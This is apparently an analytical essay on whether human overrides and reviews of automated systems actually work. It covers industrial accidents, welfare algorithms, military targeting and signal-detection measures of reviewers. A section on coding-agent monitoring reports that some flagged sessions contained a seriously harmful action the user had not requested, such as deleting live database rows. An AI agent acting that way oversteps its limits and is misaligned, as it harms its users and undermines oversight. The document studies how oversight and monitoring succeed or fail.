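On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the American broker Knight Capital began sending orders to the stock market and did not stop. The system, SMARS, normally sent out smaller orders until it had filled a customer's original order. According to Feldman's summary of the legal case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the system's servers, and nobody had checked. The old code had a feature that stopped the small orders once the customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code.

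While processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

Because the built-in stop no longer worked, the outcome depended on how quickly staff could halt the system. It averaged nearly 90,000 trades a minute, so stopping it after two minutes would still have let through about 180,000. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. The SEC (2013) found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's reading of the order, says that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. That is sensible because people are too slow to catch such failures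 themselves. But the feature Knight moved was roughly this kind of control, and it failed because nobody had tested it after the move.

### Equipment blocked by the emergency

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig relied on a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and pipes on top of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. In an emergency, its blind shear ram, a pair of powerful blades, was supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Crews regularly tested the parts they needed for everyday drilling. But neither BP nor Transocean, which owned the rig, regularly checked the emergency systems for hidden faults, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. Those systems were already faulty when the preventer was lowered to the well.

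On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well, and the explosions that followed killed 11 people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2014) concluded that the blowout preventer failed to seal the well because the drill pipe inside it had buckled. It also found disconnected wires and a drained battery in one of the preventer's two control units and a miswired part in the other. According to Business Insurance (2014), the board thought that despite these faults, the preventer could probably have sealed the well if the pipe had not buckled.

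Some other inquiries concluded that the blades did not close that night. According to Mufson (2014), in *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures*, the board thought that they probably did, but that they punctured the off-centre pipe and released huge volumes of oil. If the board is right, the override did operate, and this made the spill worse.

Better testing would have found the flat battery and the bad wiring, which was a maintenance failure. The buckling problem came from a failure to anticipate what an emergency would be like, and testing would have revealed it only if somebody had tried the blades on a pipe that was bent out of position. The pressure that made the shear ram necessary also moved the pipe to where the blades could not cut it cleanly.

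The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that worked but left its pilots with a problem they could not solve. The MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. To stop it, pilots could use cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to move the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit. Pilots normally use the motor, so the wheel is mainly a backup.

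On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to indicate that the nose was far too high shortly after the plane took off from Addis Ababa. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees, while the right one never showed more than 15.3. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down twice. About two minutes after take-off, the first officer suggested using the cutout switches and the captain agreed. Six seconds later, the software commanded the nose down again, but the stabiliser didn't move.

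But the stabiliser was still badly out of position, and the pilots had to pull hard on the controls to keep the nose up. Just over a minute after using the switches, the first officer tried to move the stabiliser by hand and said it wasn't working. By then, a warning was sounding because the aircraft was flying too fast. The faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air presses on a badly positioned stabiliser. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that investigators found the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots if the stabiliser was at least 2.5 degrees out of position.

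The crew could not turn the wheel, so they switched the motor back on. This also let MCAS act again, which pushed the nose down for about five seconds. The aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

The crew might have kept the wheel usable by flying more slowly, but the engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The faulty sensor that created the need for the override had also made the captain's airspeed reading too low and set off a stall warning that continued almost until the end. Both gave the pilots reason to keep their speed up.

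Checking the wheel on the ground, or in a slow aircraft with its stabiliser in the right place, would not have revealed the problem. The case also shows that stopping a machine and reversing what it has done are separate abilities, since the cutout switches gave the pilots only the first. In Mara's office, the hold button may stop the next refusal without recalling the letters sent that morning, and testing only the button would not reveal this.

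### Operators with little experience of the equipment

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the operators of Unit 1 had trouble telling whether their backup cooling was running. The unit had an isolation condenser, which cools steam from the reactor in a tank of water and returns the condensed water without a pump. The operators had little or no experience of running it.

INPO (2012), the American nuclear industry's safety organisation, describes plants that were in good condition and well maintained on the morning of 11 March 2011, so neglected equipment does not seem to have been the main problem. That afternoon, a huge earthquake caused a tsunami that cut off the power Unit 1 needed for the condenser's valves and the control room instruments. The operators then had to judge from indirect signs, such as the steam coming out of the building, whether the condenser was still cooling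 the reactor. Someone who had often seen it running would have known how much steam to expect. The condenser had largely stopped working, and the reactor core melted.

TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, puts the loss of the condenser first in its list of lessons from the accident response. Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks* reports that a government-appointed panel found staff were poorly trained for the crisis. More experience would not have restored the power, but it might have helped the operators realize sooner that they needed another way to cool the reactor. Their failure was therefore due partly to a lack of skill and partly to an inability to detect the problem.

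This differs from the loss that Casner and colleagues measured in airline pilots, who had learned to navigate without a computer and had forgotten some of it. Operators who have never seen a backup in use never learned the skill, so a refresher course designed for experienced staff may assume knowledge that these operators don't have.

### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The car waits until it gets an answer, so the human intervention in this case releases a car that has already stopped.

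Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had just begun to deploy its cars, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. At first they worked in this one too, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and replies slowed down. Some cars sat at intersections, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

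Waymo reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, so many cars must have stopped more than once. Some accounts of the evening say that more than 1,500 cars stalled, which is inconsistent with these figures. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

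The few cars that stayed put could still do harm. The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that reached its destination 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo was in its way. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's special hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. The hotline was meant as a backup for this situation, but the surge in requests from the cars delayed it too, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), a summary of a public hearing by the city's transportation authority. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new bookings but did not immediately clear the streets.

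At that hearing, in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports. One operator for every 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, each gets a quick answer. If 80 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A remote support team can therefore perform well for years and then fail within minutes, without anyone becoming less skilled or attentive.

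Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because each car could reach a person who could help, as long as the other cars didn't need help too. Adding more operators might not solve the whole problem. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to move them in a particular order. An operator who sees only one car at a time can't work out that order.

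There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. The city says Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. A 2024 state law requires companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds, but only from July 2026. This should help, but San Francisco's fire department says remote operators sometimes can't move a car even when firefighters reach them.

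Waymo's main technical remedy was to make its cars rely less on human decisions. It can now tell them that a whole region has lost power, so that at dark traffic lights "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a manager said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also set up alerts for sudden rises in requests for assistance. Letting the cars decide more for themselves could improve human control, because it frees remote operators to help the cars that need them. The risk is that the cars will have fewer human checks when a dark intersection is unusually dangerous.

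The remedy is specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's holiday celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide rules for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, the company paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). These events may not have overwhelmed the remote operators in the same way, but they support the city's request that companies test their emergency plans in joint exercises with local agencies and update the plans as their fleets grow.

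### A manual trip that worked

A trip is a rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, an automatic trip required at least one of two circuit breakers to open. On 25 February, during a routine start-up of Unit 1, the protection system detected too little water in a steam generator and sent the trip signal. Neither breaker opened. An operator used the manual trip on the control console 25 seconds later, according to the *Licensee Event Report* (1983) held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the reactor shut down safely.

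Single breakers had already failed at Salem, once in a test in August 1982 and once during a real shutdown in January 1983, but the other breaker in the pair had been enough. In February, for the first time in these reports, both breakers failed together, and the operators had to shut down the reactor manually.

The manual trip worked because it did not depend on the parts that had failed. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a technical report on the failures, explains that the automatic signal relied on attachments that should have opened the breakers when the attachments lost power. These had worn out because of improper maintenance, according to NRC's *Issue 75*. The manual trip used separate relays in the same breakers, so it was only partly independent. A completely jammed breaker would have defeated both methods.

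Salem's operators had other advantages. They could shut the reactor down completely with a control in front of them, while the crew of flight 302 had to disconnect one system and then repair the damage with another. The operators also did not have to work out why the automatic trip had failed. And the reactor was at only 12% power, which gave them more leeway than they would have had at full power.

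Engineers later gave the automatic system a second way to open the breakers, using the kind of coil that had worked for the operators. This made the automatic trip more reliable, but it also made the automatic and manual trips share more parts. The operators' trip would be less useful as a backup if those shared parts failed.

### What inquiries miss

The same double failure had happened at Salem three days earlier, on 22 February, when both breakers failed to open and operators tripped the reactor manually about three seconds later. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* notes that the investigation concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor and did not discover that the automatic trip had failed. The manual trip had worked so quickly that it hid this failure. If the operators had been slower, somebody might have noticed the fault before the reactor restarted.

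Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they describe many more overrides that failed than worked. Suppose people use 1,000 overrides for the first time in an emergency, and 950 of them work. If inquiries examine 40 of the 50 failures but only 10 of the successes, 80% of the overrides they report on will have failed, although the true failure rate is 5%. Because of this selection effect, five failures in six cases are almost no evidence of how often unused overrides fail.

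We also can't assume that the true failure rate is low, because accident reports leave out overrides that would fail but that nobody has needed yet. Knight's lack of a stop mechanism did no visible harm until an old piece of code started running, and Deepwater Horizon's crew drilled with a faulty emergency system. Estimating a failure rate requires tests or records that include the successes.

Accidents are much better evidence of how overrides can fail. One case is enough to show that a trim wheel can become impossible to turn, or that a hotline can fail along with the service it supports, and other designers can then check for the same weakness. Designers can also learn from successful overrides, if someone examines them. If Mara does hold a bad refusal one day, her office should find out both why she stopped it and why the software's checks let it through.

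## When was human review only a formality?

A benefit office may never face an emergency that tests whether its staff can stop a bad decision. Its mistakes are spread over thousands of files, and outsiders may discover them only years later. Courts, regulators and researchers have examined several systems in which human reviewers could reject a computer's result, or seemed able to, but changed little. This is nominal review, meaning human review that exists in the procedure but does not affect outcomes.

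### Twenty seconds a question in Poland

Poland used software to sort job seekers into three categories. An employment adviser held a short interview and entered the answers to 16 questions, and the software took eight more answers, such as age and education, from its own records. It then added up points and assigned a category. About a third of unemployed people were put in the lowest category, which shut them out of most job programmes, and they could not appeal.

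Advisers could change the category the computer assigned, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Later research put the share below 4%. Accepting the category took no extra work, but advisers who changed it had to type in a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

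Advisers also had very little time. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the adviser had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took at most four minutes. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day.

Still, the 0.58% understates how much control the advisers had. Almost half of them (49.3%) had changed a category at least once, so many knew how and had been willing to. They could also influence the result without overriding it, because they chose which answers to enter. The software listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. One adviser entered "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest category, whatever the score.

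The override rate therefore understates how much advisers affected the results, though they did not necessarily use this influence well. The ministry advised them to hide the list of answers from job seekers, who could not correct what an adviser had entered. In its training material, it suggested changing a category when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This made the override partly a way to guard against dishonest job seekers rather than to check the software.

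Nobody could tell how many people had been put in the wrong category, either. The ministry had tuned the scoring to put about 60% of people in the middle category and 20% in each of the others, without testing who needed which kind of help. Without a standard for a correct result, the 0.58% rate of changes could not show that advisers had missed errors. The interview times and the obstacles to making a change are better evidence that review was weak. Advisers mainly lacked time, and some also had little authority because their managers discouraged changes. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against it on data protection grounds.

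### Michigan staff who applied the computer's rules

Starting in about 2013, the US state of Michigan used software called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in its ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records did not fit a person's claim, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. If people did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, MiDAS automatically determined that they had committed fraud. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

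The penalties were severe. The state demanded $34,475 from Patti Jo Cahoo after she did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account, though it said it had overpaid her only $7,095.

MiDAS decided many cases by itself, but staff took part in others. Two companies that had worked on the system therefore argued in court that the people suing them had not shown an injury, because MiDAS had not decided their cases entirely by itself. The court rejected the argument. Staff who decided cases had applied the same "logic trees" as the software, and these required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to reply. The staff had to apply the computer's rule to the computer's information and, however careful they were, had no authority to correct the rule.

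It was sometimes unclear whether anyone had looked at a case. An agency witness believed that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But each step in the records was marked "batch", meaning MiDAS had taken it automatically. The steps came within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

One of the two companies, the consultancy CSG, had advised the state to have an examiner review each decision MiDAS recommended. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh, which suggests that some staff had been willing to say no.

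The state later reopened the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the first fraud findings the state had checked were wrong. That often-quoted figure covers only some of the cases. The full results, for findings that people had not appealed, appeared the following August in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

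| How the original finding was made | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings. In most of these cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

Investigators may well have helped reduce errors, because the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). But the cases sent to investigators may have been different from the start, so we can't conclude that investigators halved the error rate. The figures also leave out everyone whom investigators cleared, since the state reviewed only people it had penalised, so they can't show how often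 investigators rejected the computer's suspicions. The errors came to light because someone checked the findings again, and a count of rejections would not have revealed them.

Some of the investigators' errors came from a method they had been given. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), an interim report on cases with staff involvement, states that 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in every week she claimed. An investigator could check the division and find no mistake. Only weekly figures would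 show that she had told the truth, and the agency often struggled to get these from employers.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Michigan had already stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and it promised refunds of more than $20.8 million. Wanda Stokes, who ran the agency's parent body, told the Associated Press (2017) that "it shouldn't have happened". The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The law should prevent the worst cases, but a person required to apply the same logic trees could still turn a discrepancy into a fraud finding.

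### Australia's removal of review

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a similar mistake with averages. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, the government could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and demand repayment of benefits they had supposedly not been owed. This averaging could make anyone with irregular work appear to have lied about their earnings.

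Before Robodebt, officials investigated such differences themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt largely left people on benefits to find the evidence, sometimes years after the job had ended. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes the result as the "indiscriminate issuance of erroneous debts" to people who were already vulnerable. In 2020, the government announced refunds of A$721 million on 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

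For many debts there was no reviewer, so it would make little sense to ask which ability the reviewer lacked. People could still ask the government to reconsider, so the scheme kept a form of human intervention. But this relied on them to find errors, and they often did not understand how the government had calculated the debt. A low number of complaints would therefore have been poor evidence that the debts were right.

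### Dutch reviewers who could not see why

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay benefits, sometimes thousands of euros. From 2013 to 2019, a risk model determined which applications for childcare and rent benefits needed a manual check. The software was only part of the cause, since officials also pursued families in their own fraud investigations.

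*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, describes the procedure. Each month, the model gave every pending application or change a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff checked the highest-scoring cases, and the number checked depended on how many staff were available. These families had to wait for their payment or the increase they had asked for, which could take from one month to several for new applicants.

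The reviewers did not know the score or why the model had selected the case. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) criticises this secrecy and concludes that there was no meaningful human oversight. But hiding a score also prevents reviewers from deferring to it. These reviewers were supposed to compare each application with the law and reach their own conclusion.

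However, they were reviewing the family's application, not the model's selection of it. If a reviewer found nothing wrong, the family got its money, but late. The highest scores went disproportionately to people with low incomes, single parents and people without Dutch nationality. Clearing such families had some effect on the model, because the authority used reviewed cases to update it. According to the ministry, nationality counted for less over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch applicants. But the authority didn't remove nationality from the childcare model until October 2018, more than five years after it started using the model. A reviewer who didn't know why the model had picked a family couldn't object to the reason, so even a high share of cleared applications would not have shown that anyone was overseeing the model.

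Reviewers could also make matters worse. When they suspected an error, they asked the family for documents. If the family didn't send them, or the authority didn't record them properly, the authority could wrongly reduce the benefit. The model was updated with reviewed cases, so it might have learned these mistakes. Because officials applied the law strictly, a small error could lead to a large repayment. Reviewers lacked information about why the model had picked a family, and they probably lacked the authority to demand a smaller repayment when the error was small.

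The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model itself and concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that using nationality to calculate the risk of childcare benefit applications was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.7 million, partly for keeping records of people's second nationality (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). The ministry admitted in its letter that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield but had not thought enough about its purpose or overall results.

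### Missiles and target lists

Military operators may have much less time than benefits staff, and nobody can reverse their mistakes. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

In the first case, the system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, but their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, where others might have had a better picture of the airspace. It relied on a radio relay through a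 nearby battery. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had the authority to hold fire but lacked information, time and some of the relevant skill. Investigators could establish this by reconstructing what the crew had been able to see and do, without knowing how often crews had rejected the system's classifications.

The evidence on Israel's Lavender system is much weaker. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases.

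The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts of how officers used the system can't both be right, and an outsider would need the target files and approval records to settle the matter. If the magazine's account is accurate, officers lacked time above all, and the army did not expect them to use the little they had to question the intelligence. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a conclusion that another analyst had carefully reached, but it isn't enough to reach one independently.

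### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green thinks cases like these reveal a fault in the law as well as in particular offices. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that a person be free to depart from the computer's advice, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three kinds depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that the evidence doesn't support this assumption.

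Besides deferring too readily to algorithms (automation bias), people override them in the wrong cases. American judges often overrule a recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. In some experiments, explaining how an algorithm reached its result made people trust wrong results more.

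Green next argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it leads people to accept a bad system. His main example is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The state's supreme court was worried about the tool's errors and its effect on defendants' rights, but it allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and did not let a score determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use scores that may only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway.

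That is a good objection to the court's reasoning, but a score could change the result in a few borderline cases without determining it in most. Judges may not notice how much a score has influenced them, though, so an instruction to give it limited weight is hard to follow and harder to check.

Oversight rules also shift blame onto lower-level staff. An agency can promote an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then defend it by pointing out that staff have the last word. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision while calling it a mere "second opinion". The person who approves a bad decision can then become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over. In the Michigan lawsuit, the companies similarly cited the involvement of state employees as a reason they should not have to face the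 claim.

One reply is that Green puts too much weight on the limits of human judgment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on people's tendency to rely too much on computers and neglected the conditions in which people work. It identifies four influences on oversight: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology. Poland's advisers might have caught more mistakes if they had had half an hour for each interview and no extra paperwork when they disagreed with the system. In Michigan, even an ideal reviewer could have done little about a rule that treated silence as fraud. Because the organisations gave people so little chance to oversee the algorithms, such cases can't show that people are unable to do so.

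Some evidence also suggests that staff can catch errors. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. The lower reversal rate among Michigan's investigated cases is also weak evidence of this ability.

These replies weaken Green's claim about what people can do more than his claim about what the rules achieve. A law that only requires a human reviewer doesn't give that person half an hour, the weekly wage records or permission to disagree. Governments often buy these systems to save staff time, so they have a reason not to give reviewers that time. Better conditions might not be enough either, since some of the errors in Green's evidence came from judges, who have more authority and independence than almost any benefits officer.

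Green also opposes leaving decisions to computers alone, which would have made Michigan's results worse if investigators did any good. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start. If nobody would trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

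This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can test its reviewers before anyone depends on them, while a claimant can't. But it relies on agencies to tell the truth about their systems. In July 2017, the Dutch tax authority told the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select childcare applicants for extra checks. The regulator records that the head of the benefits office corrected this statement in April 2019, after it had opened an investigation. If a written justification had included the original statement, public approval of it would have achieved little unless someone outside the agency could also inspect the model.

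## What can an override rate show?

An agency that has to prove its reviewers catch mistakes will probably start with the override rate, which it already has. This is the share of a system's decisions that a person overrides. Polish advisers, for example, changed 0.58% of categories.

Three quantities determine it. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, h the chance that the reviewer overrides a wrong decision, and f the chance that the reviewer overrides a correct one. Then:

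override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The override rate alone gives one equation with three unknowns, so very different offices can report the same rate. Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 decisions, and neither ever overrides a correct one.

| | Wrong decisions | Share caught | Overrides | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Second reviewer | 500 | 1.8% | 9 | 491 |

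Both reviewers have an override rate of 0.09%. A reviewer whose software made no mistakes, but who wrongly held nine correct decisions, would have the same rate. Accuracy is not a much better measure. The second reviewer handled 95% of decisions correctly, but only because the software had already got 95% of them right.

Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains how to work backwards from the share of positive tests to the true share of cases. For an override rate r, the formula becomes e = (r − f) / (h − f). It fails if h equals f, because a reviewer who is as likely to override a correct decision as a wrong one gives no information about errors.

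Even when the formula works, a small mistake about the rate of false alarms can greatly change the estimated error rate. Suppose a reviewer overrides 2% of all decisions and catches 60% of errors. The software is wrong 1.7% of the time if she also overrides 1% of correct decisions, but 0.9% of the time if she overrides 1.5% of them.

### Noticing errors and being suspicious

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error when they see some evidence of one.

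Imagine that every claim arouses some degree of suspicion in a reviewer. Wrong claims arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong claims look fine. The reviewer holds every claim above a certain level of suspicion. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is where the reviewer draws the line. It is zero halfway between the averages and rises as the reviewer demands more evidence. If suspicion follows a normal curve in both groups, with the same spread, and z converts a probability into a position on that curve, then:

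d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Suppose one reviewer catches 84% of errors and holds 16% of correct claims, while another catches 50% and holds 2.3%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling wrong claims from correct ones, but c is 0 for the first and about 1 for the second. Among 10,000 claims with 500 errors, the first would hold 1,940 and the second about 470. A manager could produce this fourfold drop by telling reviewers to hold a claim only when they are sure. The office would avoid about 1,300 needless holds but miss 170 more errors, which could do more harm than good if an error can make a family lose its home.

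Sensitivity and bias need different remedies. Better information may help a reviewer who can't see what is wrong, but it may do little for one who sees it and fears the consequences of speaking up. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring and intervention as separate processes for a similar reason. A reviewer who notices 90% of errors but acts on only 20% of those has an h of 18%, the same as one who notices 18% and always acts.

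*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI models that check other systems' recommendations. It notes that a checker's accuracy can change because it got better at telling good work from bad or because it became more suspicious. All these measures also require a standard for what counts as an error. Langer and his co-authors note that for unfairness, someone must first choose what fairness means.

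### Interruptions of a coding agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code shows how easily people can mistake a measure of activity for a measure of control. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring.

But the figures don't show how well users monitored the agent, because they don't include the errors users missed. An interruption isn't necessarily a caught error, either. In 17% of cases, users stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% because they had changed what they wanted.

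Turn length also affects the interruption rate. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but experienced users may have given the agent longer tasks, which would leave more time to interrupt. If users had a constant 1% chance of interrupting every ten seconds, they would interrupt about 5% of 50-second turns and 9% of 90-second turns without being more watchful.

Data on success don't reveal missed errors either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up covering about 400,000 sessions, counts a session as a verified success only if there is firm evidence, such as passing tests. But Anthropic could not observe what happened to the code afterwards, so a session could count as a success even if both the user and the tests missed a defect. This could easily have happened with the hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

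Anthropic's August 2026 figures give more evidence of what people miss. Users rejected 3% of permission prompts, while the paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If users caught dangerous commands at the same rate and rejected nothing else, 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous. That isn't credible, so users probably had other reasons for most rejections.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate is presumably much lower in ordinary sessions, but the figure does measure harm that got past a person.

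### Disengagements in California

For about a decade, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their disengagements each year. A disengagement is a switch out of automated driving because of a technical failure or a safety concern. Sometimes the car detects a problem and hands over control, and sometimes the safety driver takes over unprompted. A total that combines the two therefore doesn't show how many errors the drivers noticed.

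Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* gives the following figures from the latest reports, which cover December 2024 to November 2025.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the reports to argue that Nuro wasn't ready to put robotaxis on the road because it had done too little testing, with poor results. By the same reasoning, Zoox's cars would be three times as good as Waymo's. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collects the reports, says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

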